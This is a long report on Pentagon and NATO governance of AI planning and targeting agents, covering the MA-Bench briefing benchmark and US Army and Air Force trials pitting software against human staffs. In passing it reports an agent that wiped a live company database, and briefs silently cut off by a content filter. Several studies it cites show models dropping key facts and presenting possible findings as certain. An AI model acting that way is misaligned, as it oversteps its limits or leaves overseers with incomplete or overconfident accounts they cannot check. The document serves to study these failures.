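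The Pentagon would have to sort these systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences, and set requirements for each category on approval, human override, audit trails, testing and training. The department would report twice a year until the end of 2032 on which systems it had approved, restricted or suspended. The committee left the content of the rules to the Secretary of Defense. It asked for requirements that are "appropriate", "operationally responsive" and "combat-effective", wording that a secretary could satisfy with either a demanding review or a light one.

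The first targeting agents could also be in use before the new policy is due. The CDAO plans to deploy them within a year of the June 2026 launch. If Congress passed section 1513 in December, the policy would not be due until December 2027, and the section does not require the Pentagon to suspend any programme in the meantime.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different text in June. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to let people supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

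Much of it comes from a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, one of several that senators introduced in May and June. Just Security compared these bills. Some of them contain more specific duties for the people who review a machine's output or for those who test the systems:

| Sponsor | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Uncertain or anomalous outputs go to a person for additional review |
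| Adam Schiff | Operators assess outputs for compliance with US and international law; tests include a realistic civilian presence |
| Elissa Slotkin | Systems used for force make no more errors than trained human operators |
| Mark Kelly | Commanders or operators understand the operational context, with help from training and design |

Gillibrand's rule would help a busy staff by directing attention to the doubtful cases. But it works only if the agent can identify those cases, and a fluent summary that leaves out one report would not look anomalous. Slotkin's test is easier to apply to object recognition than to staff work, where officers may disagree about what counts as an error in an analysis.

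None of the bills fully defines meaningful human control. Just Security points out that they also do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs, or at which step human judgement matters most. If people approve only the final product and never look at the data or assumptions behind it, their control is doubtful.

None of this was law by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version that day. The negotiators could change or drop what the committees had drafted earlier in the year.

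### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

While Congress debated limits, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, were in conflict over whether a company may set limits too. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's terms of service, which the Pentagon had accepted, barred mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the July 2025 contract was renegotiated, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both restrictions and allow "any lawful use", according to CSIS, but Anthropic refused.

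On 27 February Hegseth directed officials to label the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges Pentagon suppliers to remove Claude from products they use in their work for the department. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The label had historically been for foreign companies, according to the Washington Examiner.

The Pentagon argues that the government, acting under the law, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's chief executive, whom he called "an ideological lunatic", should not have "sole decision-making over what we do". One company's refusal also mattered a great deal in practice because, as technology chief Emil Michael admitted, the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily switch. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI,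 Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. If that is right, requiring only that a use be lawful is not enough, since it may be legal only because Congress has not yet considered it. The gaps in US rules on autonomous weapons lend this argument some support. But a company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation, because the next supplier may offer different terms and voters have no say in either.

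Anthropic went to court over the designation, and CSIS described the results in the spring as mixed. Talks continued during the lawsuit. Amodei met senior officials at the White House on 17 April, and Trump said shortly afterwards that a deal was still "possible".

Even if Anthropic had secured both of the restrictions it sought, Claude could still have done staff work, including drafting target packages. During the war with Iran, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their precise locations, according to a Washington Post report cited by the Washington Examiner. A person still had to approve each attack, so this was not a fully autonomous weapon.

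### Agents that units build themselves

All these rules depend on somebody knowing which systems exist, which is doubtful for the agents that people make with Agent Designer or Maven Agent Studio. The intelligence security official who welcomed home-made agents in the Defense One interview also conceded that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

Part of the difficulty is the number of agents on GenAI.mil. Many probably do harmless office work, but an agent can become more important without anyone changing it. An officer might build one to shorten daily reports, and a colleague in planning might start using its output for mission analysis. If the officer moves to another post, the unit may have an agent that affects its plans but has no clear owner. Illia Pashkov, who runs a software company and a newsletter on agents, told Defense One that the real danger is a confident agent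 running without "a logbook, or a human who owns the call". He mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live database.

An agent may keep the same name and instructions but interpret an order differently after its underlying model is replaced, as when Palantir removes Claude from Maven. The unit would have to test the agent again to find out. Section 1513 of the House bill calls for procedures to field systems rapidly after such changes, and the committee's summary calls for "rapid revalidation".

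The closest thing to a remedy is Section 1512, in which the House Armed Services Committee calls for a registry that tracks the version history, performance, security status and compliance of AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms. How much this helps will depend on whether an agent that one captain made in an afternoon counts as an AI system. Excluding such agents would leave those with the least supervision off the list, while including them would require someone to measure the performance of 100,000 agents. The registry is also part of a framework for deploying AI faster, and the committee wants yearly reports on how long evaluation and authorisation take. Section 1501 would add a programme for reporting AI incidents, which could reveal failures after they happen.

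The 2026 defence act already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI. But an assessment of a model would not cover the instructions and data that a unit adds when it turns the model into an agent.

### NATO's principles and the argument about human judgement

NATO takes a broader approach than Directive 3000.09. In its 2021 AI strategy, members agreed on six principles for the AI applications they develop or consider deploying: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These resemble the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020. Because they apply to AI in general, they cover even an agent that only writes summaries. People must be able to understand such an agent to an appropriate degree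 and switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But the principles are no more exact than the directive about what a reviewer has to do. They require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and leave members to work out what that means in a headquarters.

States are also discussing a new international instrument in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch's statement to the September meeting, Bonnie Docherty welcomed a draft that combines prohibitions with regulations and stresses the role of humans. But the draft is about lethal autonomous weapons, so it would do little to regulate software that prepares decisions for humans to make.

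Davidovic thinks that some agents make the required human judgement ineffective even where a person formally approves the attack. Davidovic argues that agents are useful because they take the initiative, for example by sending another sensor to look at an object, and because they decide when they have enough evidence and interpret conflicting information. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy and an intercepted message mentions fuel for a different number of trucks, the agent works out what the discrepancy means. By the time an officer sees a single coherent picture, the agent has already made the judgements that the officer was supposed to make. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use such agents to merge data or manage battles in lethal operations for the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic.

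Staff officers have always interpreted conflicting reports and dropped weak options on the commander's behalf, but an agent doing this work might be different. Clark's comments to Air & Space Forces Magazine suggest one reason. The many planners on a conventional staff have different expertise and check one another as they work, whereas people can hardly reconstruct how an AI system weighed the same factors. Staff officers also have legal duties of their own, and a commander can call one in and ask why a report is missing.

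This weakens the case against agents where the staff keeps people at the intermediate steps, with the time and sources to disagree. The kind of records the Senate committee wants would also help there. Investigators could use them after a mistaken strike, but the records would protect the people under attack only if someone read them before the strike.

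## Benchmark tests of briefing quality

The most direct public test of briefing quality is MA-Bench, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026. They gave twenty language models the documents that a planning staff would receive at the start of a crisis and asked for a mission analysis brief. They compared each brief with a list of points that planning experts wanted to see in it. The best model got 62% of the list right, and most of the failures were omissions.

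### Ten invented crises

The crises are fictional but involve real countries. In one, Operation Gulf Guardian, the US President declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast after atrocities against civilians. The headquarters has to protect civilians now and prepare plans for landings and regime change in case the President later wants them. The packet stresses that the two efforts must be kept separate, because any overlap would help Cuba, Russia and China present the whole operation as an invasion.

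The smallest packet has about 36,000 characters, roughly a seventh the length of the largest. The team left out documents that a staff writes after mission analysis, such as orders to subordinate units, because they would reveal the answers.

The experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items, each about a single claim, and sorted them into three tiers:

- Stated: the answer is in one document. For example, the brief should report that the President declared a no-fly zone and threatened to answer further killings with force.
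- Combined: the answer takes several facts from the packet.
- Inferred: no document contains the answer. A good brief on Gulf Guardian points out the tension between protecting civilians and planning for regime change.

Of these items, 1,100 describe something a brief should contain, and the other 157 describe mistakes it should avoid. In another crisis, the intelligence summary points to an Iranian proxy with only moderate confidence, so a brief loses points if it presents this as confirmed.

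Every model received the whole packet in a single prompt, with instructions to cover twelve headings, cite the source documents and stay within 3,000 words. The team discarded anything beyond that limit. Each model wrote three to five briefs per crisis, 660 in all. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, judged the briefs. It received each brief and the items with their correct answers, but not the packet, and listed the items the brief failed.

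### How the score works

The items carry different weights.

| Type of item | Points |
|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 |
| Important | +5 |
| Slightly important | +2 |
| Wrong move that the staff can recover from | −5 |
| Critically wrong move | −9 |

The score is the points earned, minus the penalties, divided by all the positive points available. Suppose a short list has two critically important items worth 9 points each, three important ones worth 5 each and two slightly important ones worth 2 each, for a total of 37 points. A brief that contains one critically important point, two important ones and one slightly important one earns 9 + 10 + 2 = 21 points and scores 21/37, or 0.57. If it also makes one critically wrong move, it loses 9 points and its score drops to 12/37, or 0.32. A perfect brief scores 1, a blank page scores 0, and a brief with more penalties than points scores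 below zero.

The 62% is the unweighted share of items that a brief gets right. It includes credit for each listed mistake that the brief avoids, so a blank page would get about one item in eight right. The best model gets 59% of the required points right.

### What the models got right and wrong

| Model | Items right | Wrong moves per brief | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 3.5 | 0.574 |
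| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 4.1 | 0.540 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 4.0 | 0.514 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56% | 3.4 | 0.505 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 3.1 | 0.485 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% | 4.9 | 0.428 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 5.0 | 0.340 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 4.5 | 0.302 |

The test covers only ten crises, so each score has a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. Muse Spark is clearly better than Gemma, but the test can't show whether it is better or worse than Grok. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves of all twenty models but came fifth because it left out more of the required points than the four models above it.

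Across the sixteen main models, briefs contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. A Gulf Guardian brief by Claude Opus 5 contains a typical missed inference. It listed the Cuban regime's weaknesses in one section and called for releasing evidence of the killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime.

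Models did best on the limits imposed by higher headquarters (72%) and on its mission and intent (66%). They did worst on the questions a commander needs answered before deciding (31%) and on identifying the coming decisions (38%). One Opus brief included the question of whether an aircraft carrier group would be available, but did not connect it to the decision that depended on it. A staff that used such a draft would get a fair restatement of its orders, but would still have to work out most of what the commander needed to know next.

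The models included 57% of the critically important items and 38% of the important ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a study of long AI-written answers, found a similar pattern: models captured core facts more reliably than the full set of relevant ones. This makes the omissions somewhat less harmful, but a typical brief still lacked more than two in five of the points without which, in the experts' view, the analysis fails.

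When the team raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from low to high, the model produced over a hundred times as much reasoning, but its score rose by less than 0.01. In three of the four families where the team compared two models, the stronger model scored higher, by up to 0.12. No scores for newer models had appeared by early December 2026, but given this pattern, they would probably be higher.

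Claude Fable 5.1's briefs also suffered from its provider's content filter, which stops output it classes as unsafe. The filter cut off nine of the fifty briefs mid-sentence without a refusal message, five of five on one crisis and four of five on another. The team graded the nine as they were. Without them, the model would have scored 0.510, about level with Opus. A military customer might get a version with different filters, so this rate isn't a reliable guide to how often the problem would occur in a headquarters. But a model can clearly work on eight kinds of crisis and then stop on the ninth. An orchestrator might also pass on a cut-off brief that an officer would notice was incomplete.

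### Seven missing governments

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failed items by looking for keywords in the judge's explanations. About 60% were outright omissions, another 8% were incomplete, and fewer than 2% were false or unsupported. The method left 28% unsorted.

In one Gulf Guardian brief, for example, Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners" where the expert item requires names. A table in the packet lists what each partner offers. Britain has a patrol in the Caribbean. Jamaica, the Dominican Republic, Colombia and Mexico can help with patrols and coordination but worry about migrants moving on to them. Trinidad and Tobago and the Bahamas are willing to take in Cubans under the supervision of the UN refugee agency.

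A fluent reader would probably miss this gap. The phrase is true and fits the sentence, and the brief cites the right paragraph of the right document three times, so the citations would hold up if checked. The gap is obvious only to someone who already knows that the table lists seven governments, or who has to call their embassies and finds no list. The word limit does not fully explain the gap, since another of Opus's briefs on the same crisis named all seven.

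The phrase omits a detail that matters for planning, because a country that will accept refugees is a very different partner from one that fears them. A more lenient editor might call the phrase a reasonable abbreviation, but MA-Bench gives no partial credit, so a vague mention fails just as an omission does.

Examiners who judge a whole performance can give much more favorable verdicts. The U.S. Army War College (2026) gave four commercial models its oral comprehensive examination, and no faculty member failed any of them. This doesn't contradict the MA-Bench results, because the models and tasks were different. The assessment methods also differ, since an oral examiner mostly reacts to the answers a candidate gives, while MA-Bench starts from a list of what the answer should include.

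The benchmark is less informative about false statements. Its judge penalises a false statement only if it breaks one of the experts' items. The judge isn't given the packet, so it can't detect an invented figure that no item covers. The evidence that omissions are common is strong, but MA-Bench does not establish that fabrications are rare.

### Omissions in other kinds of summary

Tests that do check every statement against the source also find that models omit key facts more often than they make unsupported statements. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, had 28 models summarise 1,800 conversations. They measured the share of key facts each summary included and the share of its statements that the conversation supported. GPT-5 included 82% of the key facts, and 96% of its statements had support. The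 gap was wider for long meetings, where Gemini 2.5 Pro included 62% of the key facts and 98% of its statements had support. Both models are now old. Reasoning models included more of the key facts than comparable models without reasoning, but they were no more accurate and sometimes less so.

Medicine has the closest parallel to a staff brief, because a doctor may act on a summary without reading the whole record. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' comments on 147 AI summaries. The physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and false information five times. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once, which partly explains the result. But a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also left out information. In *OmitEHR*, by Lin, Welch and colleagues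 (2026), two doctors reviewed suspected omissions in its summaries of 25 hospital stays and confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions out of ten suspected ones per summary. This count is generous because it includes omissions that only one doctor confirmed, but it may also miss some, since the doctors saw at most ten suspected omissions per summary.

A checker can test a false statement in a summary by looking for support in the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that an omission leaves no passage to start from. To find an omission, the checker has to read the source, decide what matters, and see whether the summary covers it, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save.

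Software can detect some omissions in a summary. Lin and colleagues trained a model on thousands of old summaries by doctors to predict which sentences in a record a doctor would include. Their system then flags the important sentences that a new summary lacks, in under 20 seconds and for at most 13 cents. A military staff with a good archive of past briefs could try something similar. But a detector trained on past choices may fail to flag a fact that has not been important before.

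A report can also look complete because it has all the usual headings. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared AI-written disaster reports with those of the UN and other aid organisations, using a list of 15 kinds of information. For a 2019 cyclone, the best AI reports covered about as many of the 15 as the human ones. But across three disasters, the AI reports contained only 5–11% of the official figures published on the same day. They also gave their date and issuing organisation less often than the human ones. Most of the missing figures were not available to the models, which worked from social media posts. An agent that chooses its own sources could likewise write a brief that fills every heading but lacks the figures in a database it never opened. A reader could not find that gap by comparing the brief with the documents the agent had used.

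### Guesses written up as fact

On average, MA-Bench's briefs each contained between three and five of the listed wrong moves, about two of them critical. Models were particularly weak in the section on known facts, where they made the listed mistake 44% of the time, for instance by presenting an unconfirmed report as established. Such a sentence may be harder to question than an ordinary error, because everything in it except the degree of certainty comes from the packet.

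*Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured this loss of doubt by asking three models to summarise 1,200 medical documents, with phrases such as "possible pneumonia", for a doctor taking over the patient. The summaries left out about half of the findings. Among those that remained, the models kept the original level of certainty in fewer than half and turned around 40% into plain statements of fact. They added doubt in only about 2% of cases.

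The researchers then told the models explicitly to preserve uncertain statements. This raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty to between 56% and 63%, but the models still turned about a quarter of the findings into definite statements. The models seem to understand the words. When the researchers showed one of them a phrase and asked how much certainty it expressed, the model chose the right level 78% of the time, but it lost the distinction between levels when it had to shorten and rewrite.

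All three models were small or are now outdated, and the automatic method used to match phrases made some errors, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current systems. The shift toward certainty is still a concern for intelligence work, because if "possible command post" becomes "command post" in a summary, an analyst who reads only the summary has no reason to ask for another image.

### How far the scores can be trusted

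The biggest gap in MA-Bench is that human staff wrote none of the briefs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more for each brief, so they used the experts' time on the list of items instead. Without human briefs for comparison, nobody knows whether 62% is a poor score, and a tired staff with the same packet and word limit might do worse.

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had doctors and GPT-4 summarise the same 70 simulated patient records in about 100 words each. Other doctors rated the human summaries slightly higher overall, 7.4 out of 10 against 7.0, but found that GPT-4 was less likely to omit something important. The raters were not told who had written each summary, but they guessed correctly about 90% of the time. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial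 in which the Army's staff college compared a two-student team using AI agents with a 14-student staff.

The four qualified planners who graded the same 190 items also disagreed about what counts as a pass, splitting two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge agreed with the majority on 78% of the other 164 items, so it was about as consistent with the planners as they were with each other. The team had chosen the judge's instructions using the same sample, so the 78% may be slightly too high.

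Changing the judge barely affects how the models rank, but it does change their scores. On the same briefs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.530 with the main judge and 0.638 with Claude Opus 5 as the judge.

The count of critical mistakes is the least certain result. In 22 test cases involving such mistakes, the majority of planners recorded the mistake in about two and the judge in about ten. Confusion may explain some of this difference, because "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The team later corrected 13 items whose wording was reversed. But if the planners were right, the judge finds far too many critical mistakes.

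The word limit also lowered the scores. Nearly half of the main models' briefs ran over 3,000 words and had their endings cut off. The models were just as weak on commanders' questions and coming decisions in briefs that stayed within the limit, so the cut doesn't explain that weakness. When the team removed the limit, the average score rose by about 0.10 and Claude Opus 5 moved into first place with 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's briefs grew to about 7,000 words, three times their earlier length. A headquarters could recover some of the omitted information by accepting longer briefs, but somebody would have to read them, and a busy staff might well ask another agent to summarize them.

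MA-Bench covers one step of planning under US doctrine and tests models that answer a single prompt. An agent could draft a section, return to the documents, and have a second agent look for gaps, which might catch the seven missing governments. It would also have to find the documents itself, whereas MA-Bench gives its models a complete packet. Evaluators could use the same items to grade an agent's brief, but the published scores include no agent systems, so they are only indirect evidence about Agent Network or the assistants in Maven.

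Most of the team works at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes planning agents to military staffs. Its sponsored page on Defense One, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, advertises results from Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project with the Pacific and European commands. Low scores for plain models could help Scale sell the software it builds around them.

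Meta, which makes the first-place model, Muse Spark, also owns 49% of Scale in non-voting shares, according to Fortune (2026). There is no sign that the grading favoured Muse Spark. It also ranked first when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded all the briefs, and it lost the lead without the word limit. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have published the packets, items, briefs and verdicts, so outside planners can regrade the briefs or write the missing human ones.

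## Experiments that set machines against human staffs

Several US military trials have given people and software the same kind of planning problem, whereas MA-Bench has no human briefs to compare with the models' work. The Army's staff college had both people and software write a mission analysis. The Air Force gave both a series of quick tactical problems and reported that, on the hardest set, the share of workable plans was twice as high for the best software as for people.

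### Two students with four agents

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* describes a trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers for staff work. Fourteen students worked in the usual way from a fictional order and its annexes, Army manuals and the commander's guidance, with very little help from AI. A separate team of two built agents on Vantage, a Palantir platform, and used them to produce a parallel briefing. The trial was meant to test whether agents could match the quality of a staff's products and whether an agent could stand in for a missing specialist.

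The pair considered building one agent for each branch of the staff, but settled on three and later added a fourth to write the slides.

| Agent | What it received | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | All the scenario documents, Army doctrine, the commander's guidance | Estimates for each branch of the staff, shortages, limits, facts and assumptions, tasks, risks |
| Intelligence | The order, its intelligence annex, intelligence doctrine | Descriptions of the terrain and the enemy's likely positions, a list of high-value targets, gaps in the intelligence and a plan to fill them |
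| Combined | The products of the overall and intelligence agents | A timeline, the problem and mission statements, criteria for comparing courses of action |
| Briefing | Only the products of the other agents | The slides |

All the agents ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The pair had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the agents' instructions to try to avoid bias. The briefing agent had no access to the original order, so it could not check slides against it or restore anything an earlier agent had left out.

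The staff of fourteen officers finished in about five hours, although its reported hours add up to five and a half (four and a half of analysis, half an hour on slides and half an hour of rehearsal). The pair took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. In total, the staff worked roughly 70 person-hours and the pair four. Counting the setup hour makes this comparison fairer than many others, but it is unclear whether that hour includes converting the manuals and orders into the structured form the agents used. Unlike the pair's process, the staff's also teaches the plan to the fourteen officers who will have to carry it out.

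The agents' brief scored 60% on a scale where 100% meant an exact match with the human products. Leaving out the slides that depend on graphics raised the score to 90%. The intelligence products scored 30%, because the agent could describe terrain and enemy positions in words but could not draw the maps. Weist and Kepley, an instructor and a student at the college who wrote up the trial, found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the staff's.

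The brief also lacked elements such as risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attributed to gaps in the instructions. Yet the overall agent's duties included identifying risks. Either its instructions were too vague to produce a proper assessment, or the risks it identified never reached the slides. Omission was also the most common failure in tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, so better instructions may solve only part of the problem.

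An exact match with the staff's work is an odd standard for quality. A better mission statement from the agents should have lost marks for being different, and a danger that both sides missed would not have lowered the agents' score. Weist and Kepley do not explain how a set of slides was scored as a percentage, and they do not mention independent or blind graders, so the percentages are closer to an expert's impression than to a measurement. Blinding would have been difficult anyway, because a brief without maps was obviously the machine's. The experiment used one scenario and one brief from each side, so a different pair of students might have got 40% or 80%.

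The time saving is more solid, because it is too large for any plausible timing error to erase. Its value depends on how long people then need to check the result. Weist and Kepley raise the related objection that a coherent brief can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have exposed by arguing. They answer that officers should treat an agent's draft as sceptically as any other staff recommendation. This advice is reasonable, but the two hours do not include the time needed for such checking.

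### Other trials in military classrooms

Weist, Kepley and a third officer had already tried a similar agent as the umpire of a wargame. A staff wargame plays out a plan in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, and the umpire decides how each fight ends. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) reports that when the students described every friendly action in detail, the agent's rulings consistently favoured their own side and people often had to step in. They then ran two agents in parallel, giving one the detailed description and the other only the main effort and the key tasks. The staff found the second agent's results more realistic.

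In one turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The agent ruled that the battalion would keep 75% of its combat power and the enemy only 40%, which the staff thought far too optimistic. When they asked why, the agent cited the air support and artillery that the scenario made fully available, and the staff realised they had been assuming that both would have little effect. The battalion's figure fell to 65% with weak artillery, 70% with weak air support and 55% when both were weak.

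The officers took this as proof that the agent's logic was sound. The agent's answers did move in a sensible direction when the inputs changed, and the episode exposed an unstated assumption. But it can't show that 75% was right, because there was no real battle or independent model to compare it with. The staff had also first judged the agent's rulings by whether they looked realistic, and in this case it changed its own idea of what was realistic.

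At the Marine Corps' equivalent college, a few students had access to a language model in four planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports, from surveys and usage records, that students used it most during mission analysis and when working outside their own speciality. An artillery officer assigned to plan supplies was eager to consult it. In the last and largest exercise, where more students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. Consulting the model on unfamiliar work makes sense as a way to learn, but it also means that students relied on it most where they were least able to spot a mistake. The study measured use and self-reported quality, but did not compare plans made with and without the model.

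Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, studied the next step in the planning process. They adapted Palantir's commercial AI platform to draft courses of action for a battalion and tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its output was inconsistent and, as at the Army college, it was weak on graphics.

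### How the Air Force runs its trials

The Air Force tests software on narrower and faster decisions. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) invites software companies to Las Vegas for two weeks to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during the fighting. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while the companies watch, which gives the Air Force a human baseline. The companies then write software, try it in further simulations, and revise it in response to the battle managers' comments.

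Each of the three events in 2025 focused on one of the 52 decisions the Air Force has listed for command and control.

| Event | Decision | People without the tools | Software, or people using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April | Which actions against an object are possible, permitted and desirable | No figures published | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions, about as many errors |
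| DASH-2, July | Which weapon or other asset suits a target | Three plans in about 16 minutes | Ten plans in about eight seconds, with about the same error rate |
| DASH-3, autumn | Which full course of action to take, including all supporting forces | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% of plans viable for the best tool |

In DASH-1, battle managers worked first without the tools and then with them. The second scenario was similar but not identical to the first, according to the official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), so they could not simply repeat their earlier answers. But by then they had more practice in the simulation and had spent days explaining their work to programmers, which may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated this effect from that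 of the tools by having half the crews start with the tools.

### DASH-2 and the 6,000 solutions

In the second event, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools to match weapons with targets. The task is hard because a strike may need one weapon on one aircraft, another on a second, an intelligence plane in support and a data link between them. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

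That comes to about 300 solutions per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each would need more than eight hours to review the hour's output. The software ranked its solutions by the commander's intent, so people would look at the first few. The Air Force has not published how often those few were good, which would be the useful figure.

Estimates of the gain in speed also vary. The raw times, sixteen minutes and eight seconds, differ by a factor of 120. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan and got a factor of about 400. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations came sixteen times faster. His figure might include the time a person takes to choose, which would make it the most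 relevant of the three, but he did not explain how the team calculated it.

Some of the plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team, told reporters that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he told The War Zone, a military news site, that software might, for example, choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud over the target. An experienced battle manager would catch this, but only by thinking about the weather, since the plan would otherwise look normal.

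This is compatible with the official statement that the software's errors were on a par with people's, because people's plans can fail too. The programmers also weren't entirely at fault, since the Air Force had not supplied weather data in some experiments, and battle managers consider the weather without being told to. Correcting a single algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. The companies had only two weeks to write the software, so these rates are little evidence of what a finished product could do.

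### 97% against 48%

In DASH-3 the tools had to build whole courses of action. For example, a bomber might have several possible routes to its target, each needing its own refuelling, jamming, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. Six companies and an Air Force team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the best tool reached "97% viability and tactical validity". Of the courses of action that people produced, 48% met the standard.

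The Air Force has not defined that standard in its public accounts of the trial. The closest thing to a definition is in the request for proposals, posted on BidNet Direct, a site that lists government contracts. The Air Force planned to measure how many opportunities for a decision the team recognised or missed, how fast and error-free its decisions were, and how confident the operator felt. A course of action had to combine the main attack with its supporting actions and get every participant to a planned position afterwards. Ohlund added that the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, the make-up of the force and its routes. A viable plan was therefore probably one in which the units could arrive in time with the right equipment and return. There is no public information on who judged the plans or whether they knew which ones came from software.

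The request for proposals also covers humans and machines working as a team, which is how the Air Force intends to use the tools. The 97% viability rate is for machine-generated recommendations. There is no published rate for people using the tools, although it would be the best guide to what happens in a headquarters. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Operators might beat 97% by improving such plans, or do worse if they change a sound plan under time pressure.

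The human score is low partly because of the test conditions, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training, such as an unexplained electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy ship adrift. Most of the operators knew air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including spreadsheets of how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target, and the organisers then kept them under constant time pressure. To let the companies take part without security clearance, the Air Force had replaced real performance data with unclassified approximations, so even the operators' knowledge of their own aircraft may have been of limited use.

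Ohlund told SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the group included senior as well as younger operators and that the organisers rotated them through. If viability rates by experience level were available, they would show how much of the gap came from lack of training.

The company with the best tool had also cleaned up all the data beforehand, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a headquarters, somebody would have to redo that work whenever the guidance or the forces changed. The "under one minute" figure excludes it, along with the rest of the two weeks of programming. People had the same 20 pages, but 19 minutes is a fair measure of how long they need for a new problem. The software's time would depend on whether the new problem fits data that someone has already prepared.

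DASH-3 also did little to test whether the companies had solved the weather problem. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people announced events such as a closed airfield manually. Ohlund said weather was not a primary focus, but Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the trials, told SIGNAL Media that it was important to include. The operators had to work out what a closed airfield meant for the plan, and it is unclear how such events counted in the 97%.

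### The best of seven

Seven teams entered DASH-3, and the Air Force reported a viability rate for only one. The highest score in a group tends to exaggerate how well the winner would do on a new set of problems, because luck helps decide who comes first. Suppose seven tools each produce a viable plan 85% of the time, and graders check 30 plans from each. The scores will differ by luck alone, and the best of the seven will average about 93%.

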